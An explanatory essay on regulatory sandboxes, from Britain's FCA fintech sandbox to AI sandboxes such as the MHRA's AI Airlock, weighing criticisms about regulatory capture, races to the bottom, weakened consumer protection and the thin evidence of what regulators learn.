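# Regulatory sandboxes and the risk of capture: the criticisms and how they apply to AI

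## What is a regulatory sandbox, and why did the idea spread to AI?

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test new products on real customers for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed or a lower risk of punishment. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first one in 2016 to help fintech firms, which offer financial services built on internet or smartphone technology. More than 50 countries have since followed, and governments now use the same model for artificial intelligence.

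Supporters expect sandboxes to help new firms reach the market more easily and to help regulators learn about technology that their rules did not foresee. Critics worry about how sandboxes affect regulators and customers. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, urged caution in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019), one of the first critical studies of the model. Sofia Ranchordás, a scholar of European public law, treats sandboxes as a recent branch of a much older practice, lawmaking by experiment. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), she criticizes how regulators design them.

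### How the British sandbox works

In Britain it is a criminal offence to provide financial services without authorisation (Ferguson, 2016). A start-up with an idea for a savings app therefore had to pay for a licence before it could find out whether anyone wanted the app. Firms that already held a licence worried that the FCA might later object to a novel product and punish them for it. The founding report, the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), proposed a "safe space" to deal with both problems.

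Firms apply to join the sandbox, and the FCA chooses among them. Its *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions. The product must fall within the FCA's remit and serve the British market. It must be a real innovation, so the existence of many similar products counts against a proposal. It must promise consumers something better, such as a lower price or stronger security. The firm must be ready to test, with a plan, money and safeguards in place. The firm must also need the sandbox, and its claim is weaker if it already has its own FCA supervisor to answer its questions.

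According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff screen applications within two or three weeks, and a panel of senior decision-makers then takes another eight to twelve weeks to review those that remain. Firms cannot appeal a rejection. Each successful firm gets a case officer, who helps it design the test and obtain any legal cover it needs.

For the first cohort the FCA received 69 applications and accepted 24. The FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms on the second anniversary* (November 2016) names the eighteen firms that were about ready to test. The FCA moved the other six to the second cohort. Half of the eighteen were working with blockchain or a similar shared ledger. Most were small, but the group also included HSBC, Lloyds and the charity Citizens Advice, which had a tool for comparing debt solutions. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory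 Sandbox* puts the running total at over 200 firms from more than 630 applications, or roughly one in three, which is close to the first cohort's acceptance rate.

Restricted authorisation, one of several forms of legal cover, is a licence that allows only the test and holds the firm only to the requirements that suit a test of that size. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the regulator used this tool more than any other in the first year, and the vast majority of the start-ups it accepted needed it.

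A firm that is unsure how a rule applies to its product can ask for individual guidance, in which the FCA explains how it interprets the rule for that test. The FCA will not act against a firm that follows this guidance. If the test would plainly break a rule, the FCA can grant a waiver, which means the rule will not apply to a named firm for a set period. To do so, the FCA must be satisfied that compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the FCA's own objectives, one of which is consumer protection. It can waive only its own rules, not national or international law.

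Where neither guidance nor a waiver will do, the FCA can write a "no enforcement action" letter. This is a promise not to discipline the firm over the test so long as the firm keeps to the agreed terms. The promise ends with the test and covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action, so the firm remains liable to its customers. (The FCA did concede in 2015 that a waiver, a letter or individual guidance might make it harder for customers to claim damages for breach of statutory duty.)

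Sandboxes involve less deregulation than the name may suggest. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the scheme's main page for applicants, warns that the sandbox is "not regulatory exempt" and that firms still need a licence for any regulated activity. Regulators also granted waivers long before anyone spoke of sandboxes. According to Allen, a sandbox differs because it gives the firm continuing guidance during the test and signals to entrepreneurs that the country is open to them.

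The FCA keeps tests small by capping the number of customers, though the group should be large enough to yield meaningful statistics. Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, ordinary consumers should not bear the risks of a test. They keep the right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service and to seek compensation from the national scheme if the firm fails. Sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims. The FCA also adds safeguards to suit the product. For tests of automated financial advice, it usually had qualified advisers check the algorithm's recommendations. When one firm promised to sell homeowners' houses within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value interest-free, the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the houses did not sell.

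A test normally lasts about six months. The FCA at first ran two cohorts a year, but has taken applications all year round since August 2021 (McKee and Troullinou, 2022, *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox*). Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can stop at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. In the first year, one firm used its plan because too few people had signed up. After the test, each firm sends the FCA a final report on the results. If it wants to carry on, it applies to have the restrictions on its licence lifted.

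### Australia's exemption and the innovation hub

Australia's first scheme had almost none of this machinery. In December 2016 the country's financial regulator, ASIC (2016), issued a blanket exemption that let an eligible fintech business test certain services without a licence for up to 12 months, on up to 100 retail clients. The business could begin 14 days after notifying ASIC and showing that it had arrangements for complaints and compensation, without having to apply and wait for a decision, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox explained in *Fintech startup licensing exemptions released by ASIC*. ASIC did not pick the participants in advance, though it kept the power to exclude a business, for instance one that was not innovative, according to another law firm, Allens.

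This design leaves a regulator little room to favour one firm over another. The regulator presumably also learns less, since it hardly needs to speak to the firms. Australia has since moved some way towards selection. The scheme that replaced the exemption in September 2020 allows tests of up to 24 months, but ASIC's *Enhanced regulatory sandbox* guidance requires a firm to explain why its service is new and its public benefit outweighs any harm. The scrutiny is still lighter than in Britain. ASIC ordinarily decides on the form alone, and if it has not answered within 30 days, the exemption starts automatically.

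An innovation hub, by contrast, advises firms on how the existing rules apply to them but doesn't relax any. The FCA opened one in 2014, before its sandbox, and helped more than 175 businesses in the first year. The hub can give a firm an "informal steer", an early view of what the rules might mean for a product. Firms rely on it at their own risk, because the FCA reserves the right to change its view.

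Officials use the word "sandbox" loosely. Ranchordás mentions a "sandbox" run by the French data protection authority, CNIL, that offers advice, much as a hub does, but permits no departure from data protection law. An objection to suspending rules does not apply to such a scheme, but an objection to close contact between regulator and firm might still apply.

### Experiments and capture

Ranchordás places sandboxes within experimental regulation, in which officials apply rules for a limited time or to a limited group and evaluate the effects before applying them more widely. In her example, lawmakers raise the speed limit on a few motorways by 20 km/h at weekends for a fixed period, then compare traffic flow and air quality with roads that keep the old limit. Ideally, such an experiment covers a representative part of the population and is authorised by statute. A sandbox is narrower, because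 the regulator gives special treatment to a handful of firms that asked for it and sets separate terms for each.

That difference is one reason the debate so often turns to regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts the interests of the industry it oversees before those of the public. For example, a restaurant inspector is captured if she overlooks dirt in a large chain's kitchens because she hopes the chain will hire her.

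Cognitive capture occurs when a regulator that depends on industry for its information gradually adopts industry's views, even without job offers, bribes or pressure. Suppose a town's building inspector learns everything he knows about a new kind of insulation from the company that makes it. He is honest and visits every house, but he looks for the faults the company told him about. A sandbox puts officials in a somewhat similar position, since a case officer works for months with a firm that understands its product far better than the officer does. In a second article, *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Allen considers these conditions highly conducive to capture.

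### The case for sandboxes

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance at the University of Hamburg, made the case for an AI sandbox in a 2023 post on the Oxford Law Blogs. He saw a deadlock between people who wanted strict rules for AI immediately and people who feared that early rules would stifle it. He argued that a sandbox could give both sides much of what they wanted.

His argument starts with speed and legal certainty. A company that does not know how the law will treat its product may delay or drop the product, and investors will value the company lower. In a sandbox, the company can ask the regulator directly and get to market sooner. The FCA had made the same argument in 2015, estimating that regulatory uncertainty could lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of some 8% of a product's lifetime revenue, and could lower a firm's valuation by about 15%. Those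 estimates came from medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, so they make the problem plausible in finance or AI but do not show how large it is there.

Ringe also points out that legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Ringe thinks the text was already partly out of date two years later, before legislators had passed it. Such a law is very hard to overhaul once it is in force, whereas a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly.

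He also does not accept that this must harm consumers. Companies will release AI products anyway, and in a sandbox they do so on a small scale, under a supervisor who may catch a danger before the product reaches everyone. This part of the argument is arguably stronger for AI than it was for finance. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, from the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that a generative model's output can vary even when the input stays the same. This makes it difficult to judge in advance whether a system will comply with the law, so somebody has to watch it in use. The paper gives the example of France's public employment service, which brought a generative AI tool for jobseekers to CNIL's sandbox. CNIL recommended standard prompts that discourage users from typing in personal data, and filters that block sensitive terms.

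The French case also illustrates regulatory learning, the last part of Ringe's argument. What a regulator learns from a trial can improve the rules for everyone, including firms and customers outside the sandbox. Even Allen gives this some weight. In 2019 she thought the best reason for a sandbox, though not a conclusive one, was to try out new ways of coping with financial innovation.

Ringe admits that a sandbox can go wrong through weak safeguards, narrow scope, inconsistency or unforeseen consequences, and that a good one is expensive because it needs enough expert staff. He thinks the benefits are far larger, though his post offers no data on either. He was scornful of the sandbox in the draft AI Act because it would have given national authorities no power to depart from the Act's requirements. He wanted a real "experimentation clause" that would let the supervisor apply the law flexibly.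 His critics fear this relief from the rules, but Ringe saw little to attract companies without it.

### From finance to AI

The model spread quickly, partly because regulators hoped to learn from it and partly because countries wanted to attract fintech businesses. In its founding report, the FCA wrote openly of keeping Britain's place as Europe's leading fintech hub. Commentators credited the sandbox with helping London become the world's leading hub, and according to Allen, other countries hurried to adopt their own sandboxes to show that they welcomed entrepreneurs. By 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted about 100 sandbox initiatives worldwide. The ScaleUp Institute now puts the number at 199, in 92 countries. Regulators of energy, health care, telecommunications, data protection, self-driving cars and the practice of law also took up the idea.

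The idea moved easily from finance to AI. Some of the first firms in the FCA's sandbox were already testing automated financial advice. PYMNTS's *UK Regulator FCA Launches Supervised AI Trials for Banks* reports that the FCA has since set up supervised live trials in which financial firms use AI for tasks such as debt resolution and complaint handling. Lawmakers who had to write rules for a fast-moving technology could borrow both the scheme and the argument for it from finance. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology, 31 of them national schemes focused on AI.

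These schemes differ as widely as the British and Australian ones did. Brazil launched its sandbox before it had an AI law. Singapore's brings together developers and outside testers to work out common ways of evaluating generative AI. In the United States, Utah can exempt a company from state rules for up to two years while the company runs a pilot. The largest expansion is in the European Union, where the AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join a shared one. In May 2026, the European Commission was still working out the common rules for running them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

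## How could a sandbox lead to capture, lower standards and weaker consumer protection?

In 2019, when the oldest fintech sandbox was three years old, Allen thought it too soon to say whether the model's merits outweighed its drawbacks. She accepted that a reader of her arguments might reasonably want the United States to have no sandbox. But the US Treasury had called for one in July 2018, and she worried that Congress would create it too hastily. So she spent much of the article designing a sandbox that would do as little harm as possible.

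Allen's best argument for having a sandbox at all was the chance to try new methods of regulation. For example, the law professor Saule Omarova had proposed in 2012 that a public body should approve complex financial products before anyone could sell them, much as the US drug regulator approves medicines. Allen saw little hope of Congress imposing this on the whole market, but a sandbox could test it on a few firms.

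In 2019 Allen thought that what regulators learned from a sandbox might make it worthwhile, but by 2025 she had become more critical. She objects to discussing a sandbox's design before asking whether there should be one, and she finds "scant—if any—hard evidence" that sandboxes have improved public welfare. She also argues that regulators could learn much of the same from informal talks with start-ups, or through an innovation hub, without relaxing any rule.

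### How a regulator could become captured

The capture Allen fears would happen step by step. By picking a firm, the regulator lends it approval. The regulator then relies on the firm to explain the technology. After months of work, the regulator wants the firm to succeed, and when the test ends, it struggles to restore the rules it relaxed.

A place in a sandbox suggests to investors and customers that a regulator has examined the firm and approved of it. That is valuable to a start-up, but it also ties the regulator's reputation to the firm's. According to Allen, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long refused to judge the merits of investments to avoid seeming to endorse them.

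A sandbox may also harm the firms left outside it. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, are more sympathetic to sandboxes than Allen is and think a well-run one could bring consumers significant benefits, but they worry about the privilege it gives the chosen firms. A company in the sandbox can sign up customers on a temporary licence while its rival is still applying for a full one. The sandbox company also gets free guidance from the regulator, while its rival has to pay a law firm, which cannot promise that the regulator will agree with its advice.

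This privilege could itself lead to a cruder kind of capture than cognitive capture. Knight and Mitchell draw on the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries acquire regulation and use it to keep competitors out. A firm inside the sandbox has reason to want few others admitted, and officials who control a scarce privilege can demand something in return. Knight and Mitchell concede that there was too little data to tell whether any of this was happening. They recommend practices to limit the privilege, and do not argue for abolishing sandboxes.

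Some schemes already give officials less scope to favour particular firms. The FCA's demand for real innovation could exclude the second firm to propose a good idea. In Utah's fintech sandbox, which opened in 2019, an applicant's chances instead improve if a competitor is already inside, and officials must explain a rejection in writing. Australia's first scheme went further and let any eligible firm take part. It also made firms tell customers that they had no licence and that some of the usual protections did not apply, so taking part hardly implied official approval. Only six firms had used the scheme when Allen wrote, and she suggests that this warning may be one reason. The paradox in Knight and Mitchell's title is that a sandbox must offer firms a benefit to attract them, but any such benefit may disadvantage their rivals.

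Allen proposes that regulators consult the public on their selection criteria and explain how each one serves the sandbox's goals. She would drop any test of "genuine innovation" because she doubts financial regulators can judge it. She would also exclude the technology giants and the largest banks, although the FCA has admitted some of Britain's biggest banks. Publishing criteria makes favouritism easier to spot but does not remove discretion. The FCA has published its criteria, but its staff must still decide how much benefit to consumers is enough.

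Once a firm enters the sandbox, its staff explain the product to officials who may know banking well but have never supervised a technology start-up. Allen cites the legal scholar James Kwak, who observes that people care what others think of them, especially those they meet regularly. A case officer who talks to a founder every week may start to see each delay from the founder's point of view.

Allen does not propose keeping regulators and firms apart, because their closeness also produces most of the benefits. It lets the regulator see new technology early and notice bad management before it does much damage. She wants regulators to hire people who can check a firm's algorithms, data and security for themselves. She also borrows the idea of a "regulatory contrarian" from fellow law professors Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz. In her version, this is a supervisor who never meets the firms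 and to whom case officers must justify what they do. This seems sensible, though the contrarian would still learn about each firm mainly from the case officer, and so would need independent technical advice.

Running a sandbox takes money and expert staff. Allen cites a 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance, in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. A regulator that is short of expert staff is most likely to accept a firm's account of its own product.

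Her closest historical example is the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, which relied on broad principles and cooperation with firms. This approach won general praise until the 2008 financial crisis, after which critics called it too "light touch". The authority did not run a sandbox, but its record shows that cooperative regulation can become lenient. That is some reason for concern about sandboxes, though we can't infer from it how often they will become lenient too.

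Deirdre Ahern, another law professor, warns that a regulator can become a "cheerleader" for a firm it has admitted. According to Allen, Ahern argues that a sandbox gives regulators the job of improving choice, price and efficiency, which is very different from reducing risk. Allen adds that the regulator takes on some responsibility for the firm's success. If the firm fails or harms its customers, people will presumably ask why the regulator chose it.

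Allen (2019), in *Sandbox Boundaries*, argued that a regulator trying to build up its country's fintech industry has reason not to share what it learns with regulators abroad, who might pass the information to their own firms. Even a regulator willing to share may hold back if it expects others to do the same. Countries could agree to use shared information only for regulation, but she thought such a promise would be extremely hard to police. She offered this as a prediction and gave no example of a regulator withholding information.

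The record of the Global Financial Innovation Network does not settle the matter. The FCA helped to found the network in January 2019 to share knowledge and run tests across borders. According to Allen, 38 firms applied to its first round of cross-border tests, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. There has been no second round. But she attributes the low numbers partly to the need to satisfy different rules in each country, which is probably a better explanation than secrecy.

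### When the Canadian tests ended

Allen warned in 2019 that when a test ended, officials who had put months into a product might go easy on it to help it find a market. Douglas Sarro, a law professor, describes a real case in *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), which studies how Canada's provincial securities regulators dealt with crypto trading platforms, where customers buy and sell digital currencies.

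As Allen recounts the study, the platforms still could not comply with securities law when they were due to leave the sandbox. The regulators made the exemptions permanent rather than enforce the law, which would in practice have shut the businesses down. Allen is not surprised, since a business with staff and customers is much harder to rein in than one that has yet to open.

Sarro also doubts that the special terms protected customers well. He found that regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they already knew from ordinary securities trading, or when customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction. The regulators had the legal power to stop the platforms, but he notes that using it might have undermined their efforts to look friendly to innovation.

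The Canadian case is good evidence that a sandbox's time limit may not hold, but it is weaker evidence of capture. A regulator that cared only about the public might also have kept the special terms, for instance if it feared that customers would otherwise move to unsupervised foreign platforms. Crypto may also be an unusually hard case. Allen argues that crypto businesses profit mainly from avoiding rules that bind everyone else. If so, they would find it harder to comply than most fintech firms would. She says it would not be surprising if indefinite extensions became common, but one industry in one country is not enough evidence that they will.

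Allen's 2019 design limits each test to a year and lets the regulator stop it early if the product harms customers or becomes too complex to understand. Under a sunset clause, the whole scheme would expire after perhaps ten years unless Congress renewed it. Canada's experience suggests that the limit on individual tests is the weaker safeguard, because a regulator may be able to extend its own deadline. A sunset clause leaves the decision to the legislature, which has not spent months working with the firms, though legislators would still hear from the firms' employees and customers.

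### Races to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, regulators or jurisdictions compete to attract firms by lowering their standards. This can happen among agencies within one country, as firms look for the most lenient one, or among countries that want to host a growing industry.

Competition among agencies is a particular danger in the United States, where many of them regulate finance. Allen gives the example of an automated adviser that recommends investments, bank accounts and insurance. It might have to deal with the SEC, several federal banking regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and insurance supervisors in every state.

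In 2016 the Republican congressman Patrick McHenry introduced a bill to simplify this. It would have required a dozen federal agencies to each open an innovation office. A firm would apply to one of them and propose its own way of meeting the aims of the rules it wanted to avoid. If the agency agreed, they would sign an "enforceable compliance agreement", which would block almost all action against the firm by other agencies and the states. A state could still sue if the agency had acted arbitrarily and the firm had substantially harmed the state's consumers. Other agencies could join the agreement later, but the first agency would set the terms.

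Allen warned that this could lead start-ups to keep going to the most lenient agency, and agencies that wanted more jurisdiction to compete to be that agency. She proposes instead a committee of all the main financial regulators, which would decide whom to admit and on what terms, and then hand daily supervision to the best-suited agency. Firms could not shop around because only the committee could admit them. However, a mistake by the committee would bind almost everyone, since its decisions would also override the other regulators. Allen would leave the states only very limited powers to step in.

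Congress did not pass the bill, so nobody knows whether the race would have started. The states' experience suggests that lenient rules alone do not attract many firms. Arizona opened the first state sandbox in 2018. Allen found that six firms had used it when she looked in 2019, and by 2025 she counted one current participant and thirteen former ones. A state sandbox reaches only that state's residents, and founders also care about where they can hire skilled staff and want to live.

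The CFPB came closer to what Allen feared. In December 2018 it proposed a sandbox that would give firms two years of relief and protect them from state and federal enforcement and from private lawsuits. Trade associations could apply as well as individual firms. Twenty-two state attorneys general objected that the bureau had no power to do this, and said the proposal might hand companies "a permanent get-out-of-jail-free card". Allen found the proposal ironic, because Congress had created the bureau after the financial crisis partly to stop regulators from undercutting consumer protection. The proposal shows that a federal agency was ready to override stricter states, but not that agencies were competing to offer firms looser rules.

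Countries compete to look "open for business", a phrase Allen takes from Ross Buckley and other legal scholars. Knight and Mitchell report similar motives in two US states. Arizona said its sandbox sent "a strong message" about its leadership in innovation, and Utah wanted to attract innovative products. Allen adds that innovators may also take such signals to mean that the government will put their products ahead of fully enforcing the law.

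There is much less evidence that countries have lowered their standards in response to one another. Allen conceded in 2019 that nobody had the data to say whether the signal attracted business, let alone whether the gain was worth the loss of protection. She could point to an older parallel, the competition between London and New York that many people blame for a general loosening of standards before the 2008 crisis. In *Sandbox Boundaries* she mentioned former tax havens that were adopting loose rules to attract crypto firms, and called this "perhaps the beginning" of a race. Australia's 2020 reform is mixed evidence, because it allowed longer tests but required more of firms.

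The signal should also weaken as more countries send it. A government that wants to stand out may have to offer firms something extra, such as looser conditions, or it may decide that the signal is no longer worth the expense. International cooperation could set a minimum standard, but Allen doubted that the Global Financial Innovation Network would do so. The network admits only regulators committed to supporting financial innovation, which leaves out those most likely to insist on strict terms.

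On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed common principles for sandboxes, with minimum elements for a shared framework, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). This could discourage countries from undercutting one another. However, the text is only a recommendation, and it also recommends that governments keep the burden on innovators low.

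### Why negotiated conditions may protect consumers less

A sandbox usually replaces some general rules with conditions for one firm. In principle, these conditions could protect customers as well as the rules would, or better. For instance, the FCA demanded extra capital from the house-selling firm, which dealt with a danger that a general rule might have missed. But Allen thinks negotiated conditions are unlikely to protect customers as well as the rules they replace.

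One reason a sandbox could lower standards is that the firm helps to write them. Its founders may understand their software very well but know little about why the industry has its rules. They also want to launch quickly and cheaply. Suppose a start-up wants to replace a lender's staff with an algorithm. It may regard the paperwork on refused loans as a waste of time, without realising that applicants use it to find errors or prove discrimination. An official who knew lending well would object, but one who felt he didn't understand the algorithm might not.

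A regulator and a firm can also settle the terms of a sandbox test in private, whereas an American agency writing a general rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. Allen points out that the people affected by the test may have no way to find out its terms, let alone object to them.

Small tests may miss some harms. Automated investment advice could look safe with a few hundred customers, but if millions of people later follow the same model, they may all sell the same assets in a panic and worsen the fall in prices. Allen therefore wants regulators to consider what a product would do at full scale before they admit it to a sandbox, and to put consumer protection and financial stability first whenever these conflict with innovation.

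Knight and Mitchell think it is still unclear how serious the danger to consumers is. They note that the schemes they studied build in protection from the start. Australia requires insurance to compensate customers, and Arizona and Utah make firms explain how they will protect customers if the test fails. They say that whether this works depends on how well regulators carry it out. The FCA was satisfied with its own safeguards after the first year, but Allen notes that the FCA based this partly on having worked with firms to design them, which shows effort but is little evidence of how customers fared.

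## What do regulators learn from sandboxes, and how good is the evidence?

The dangers described so far might be worth accepting if regulators learned enough from sandboxes to improve the rules for everyone. Ranchordás doubts that regulators can learn much from sandboxes as they are usually designed, and Allen finds that ten years of trials have produced little.

### What a legal experiment needs

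*Experimental Regulations for AI* (Ranchordás, 2021) sets out what a sound legal experiment requires. Officials should state clear objectives in advance, apply the experimental rule to a representative sample, and evaluate the results periodically or at the end. The trial should also last long enough for its effects to appear. Open discrimination by an AI system may draw complaints at once, but subtler discrimination can take much longer to show.

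These requirements serve internal and external validity. A trial has internal validity if the change in the rules caused the result. It has external validity if the result would hold outside the trial. Suppose a city lets ten cafés serve alcohol without a licence for a summer, and noise complaints do not rise. Unless officials also watched similar cafés that kept their licences, they cannot tell whether licences are unnecessary or wet weather kept people indoors. If all ten cafés are in a business district, the result is also a poor guide to residential streets.

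Governments often fail to meet this standard even in ordinary legal experiments. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed two decades of such experiments and found methodological flaws in most. According to Ranchordás, some had contradictory objectives or badly chosen samples. Sometimes officials adopted the measure before the trial had ended, or used the trial to support a decision they had already made. In 2012 the Netherlands let dentists across the whole country set their own prices as an experiment, which left no comparison group. Political pressure then ended the trial early.

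Ranchordás sees similar weaknesses in sandboxes. Regulators choose their methods case by case, and the firms they admit are not representative. The FCA, for example, picks firms because they are unusually innovative and ready to test, so they can hardly be typical of the market.

She asks regulators to say beforehand what they are testing, to find a comparable group outside the sandbox, and to decide in advance who will evaluate the results and how, though she does not expect a sandbox to match a clinical trial. She also wants them to assign participants at random where they can, which she considers difficult but not impossible. A regulator with more suitable applicants than places could draw lots, then follow both the applicants it admits and those it turns away.

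### When unequal treatment is justified

An experiment of this kind deliberately treats people unequally. In a 2008 case before the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Maduro accepted that this can be lawful if the trial is temporary and follows objective criteria. Ranchordás adds that the difference in treatment should be no greater than the experiment needs. Her legal and methodological objections are closely connected, because the government has no good reason to treat people unequally in a trial too badly designed to produce useful evidence.

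The French financial regulator has complained, much as Knight and Mitchell do, that sandboxes disadvantage comparable innovators who fail to get in. Many sandboxes also lack the statutory basis that Ranchordás expects of an experiment. They rest only on the regulator's general powers, so the legislature may never have decided whether firms should be treated differently. Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act are an exception, because the Act explicitly provides for them.

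Sandboxes also raise an ethical question because they test products on real people. Ranchordás warns that the word "experiment" can make a political choice look scientific. If a trial could never have produced reliable knowledge, its customers took a risk mainly for the firm's benefit.

### Which firms the regulator sees

Allen points out that firms volunteer for a sandbox and the regulator then selects among them, which skews what the regulator can learn. The regulator learns nothing about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that deny the law applies to them.

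Suppose three companies offer workers an advance on their wages. One gets a lending licence and follows the rules. Another insists that its advances are not loans and ignores the rules. The third applies to the sandbox and asks to be excused from stating an annual interest rate. After six months the regulator will know in detail why the third company finds this requirement burdensome. It may not know that the first company complied at little cost, or that the second is doing most of the harm.

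This bias probably makes rules look more burdensome than they are, because the regulator hears mostly from firms that have trouble with them. The FCA's requirement that a firm need the sandbox is a sensible way to ration places, but it strengthens the bias.

### What a small trial can miss

Even if its customers are perfectly representative, a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. If a new lending app seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, for example, a trial with 500 users has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of showing no serious harm, assuming the cases are independent. If a million people then use the app, it will seriously harm about 1,000 of them.

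If a trial with 500 users shows no serious harm, the regulator can rule out only rates above about 6 in 1,000 by the usual 95% standard. At a true rate of 6 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harm among 500 users would be just under 5%. There could therefore still be almost 6,000 serious cases among a million users. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case when the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the regulator would need about 3,000 users.

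Small trials are much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. A harm that affects 1 user in 50 would almost certainly show up among 500. But this assumes that the test users resemble later customers, and that the harm appears and someone notices it before the trial ends. A loan may go wrong only in its second year, long after a six-month test is over. A cap on the number of customers protects people during the test but also makes rare harms harder to find.

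### What the fintech studies measured

Economists have mostly studied whether sandboxes help the firms inside them. The best-known study is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Giulio Cornelli and co-authors at the Bank for International Settlements. They used differences in when firms joined the British sandbox, and compared firms that entered with firms that did not. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising capital by 50%. It also improved firms' chances of survival and led to more patents.

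The funding result may be fragile. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan re-examined it in 2024 with a method that let the effect vary between sandbox rounds. They found that a single round accounted for the gain and that the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. They also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, other fast-growing companies in its industry seemed to raise more money, which counts against the worry that sandbox firms simply take investment away from their rivals.

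Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo (2020) compared countries instead of firms. They matched nine countries that had a sandbox with nine that did not but had similar national competitiveness scores, and found that sandboxes increased venture capital investment in fintech. However, a government that opens a sandbox probably supports fintech in other ways too, and may offer grants or tax relief. Matching countries on general competitiveness does not control for that difference.

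Even a reliable effect on funding would not show that the public benefits. Allen notes that Cornelli and his co-authors could not rule out that investors treat admission as the regulator's endorsement. If they do, the sandbox may direct money to the firms the regulator chose without improving any products. Survival and patents don't show public benefit either, because a lender can survive for years on hidden fees and an invention can be new without being much use to customers.

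Cornelli and his co-authors accept this limit. They write that their results do not necessarily mean sandboxes improve welfare overall, since sandboxes often cost public money and regulators have other aims, such as protecting consumers and keeping the financial system stable. Allen adds that the available studies concentrate on innovators and do not show how sandboxes have affected regulation. The FCA's own 2017 review also leans towards innovators. Three of the four successes Allen lists from it are mainly benefits to firms: a faster route to market, easier access to finance and more products tested.

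The 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance, written with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, did consider a public goal, bringing financial services to people who lack them, and concluded that sandboxes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it. It also found that sandboxes are costly to run and that regulators could settle most of the questions that arise in sandbox tests without a live trial. These conclusions deserve some weight because they rest on the early experience of regulators, many of whom had reason to speak well of their own schemes. But they are informed judgements, and the report did not measure the effect of sandboxes.

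The Global Financial Innovation Network's cross-border trial had only two live tests, too few to show whether regulators learn more when they work together.

### What the AI Airlock found

AI sandboxes are newer, but one has published a good deal about its results. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, opened its AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where the existing rules do not suit AI. The pilot received 40 applications and accepted five, of which four finished, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

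One participant, AutoMedica, had a tool that answers medical questions by looking up official clinical guidelines. In a test of 436 questions, the tool never invented information, while a baseline model did so 23 times. This is good evidence that looking up the guidelines reduces errors, but weaker evidence that errors are rare enough for use in hospitals. By the same arithmetic as before, a clean result on 436 questions rules out only error rates above about 7 in 1,000, and only if the questions are typical of what doctors ask. The MHRA recognised that such errors may be rare in testing before a product goes on sale, so it stressed the importance of reporting them afterwards.

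Another participant, Newton's Tree, tested a dashboard that monitors AI devices in use. The trial covered 180 reports at two hospitals and found that clinicians at one of them were relying too heavily on the AI, partly because of tiredness, distraction and lack of time. The MHRA probably could not have learned this from the company's paperwork, but it warned that the sample might be too small to detect small effects and that the results might not hold at other hospitals.

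The MHRA acknowledged other weaknesses too. In a test with Philips of artificial radiology reports, the same dataset was used to train the language model and to test its output, contrary to best practice. There was no time to assess the clinical accuracy of the feature that Philips wanted to test. The Airlock team also did not see the datasets that firms used or review their technical files. It thought this appropriate because it was looking for gaps in the rules, not deciding whether to approve the products. But it therefore had to rely on the firms' accounts of their own results, and cognitive capture can begin with that kind of reliance.

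Researchers from the University of Nottingham independently evaluated the Airlock pilot, partly by interviewing 25 people who took part. Participants found the process open and useful, though many wanted more time. Their approval doesn't show that the pilot reached the right conclusions.

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven candidates from 51 applications. As the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains, the agency chose them to fit three regulatory problems, so that it could examine each through more than one product. This comes closer to Ranchordás's standard, because the MHRA decided on its questions first and then looked for firms that could help answer them. But the phase's "real-world testing" used past or synthetic data, so it could not show how doctors and patients would fare once they depended on the product.

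### Whether any rules changed

The MHRA published its findings from both phases. The pilot led to 40 recommendations and the second phase to another 31, some of them addressed to manufacturers. Turning the recommendations into rules has taken longer. The MHRA called this one of the defining challenges for the third phase, which is funded for three years from April 2026. The research agency Woodnewton, which evaluated the second phase, found that participants' most consistent concern was the need for clearer guidance and policy changes.

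The Airlock also supplied evidence to a national commission on AI in healthcare, which published 44 recommendations in September 2026. The government accepted all of them the following month (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). This commits the government to act, but it has not yet made new rules. The commission also heard from patients, clinicians and companies, so it will be difficult to tell how much the Airlock influenced any eventual rule. The programme is growing, and in November the MHRA announced a sandbox for AI mental health tools (MHRA, 2026, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*).

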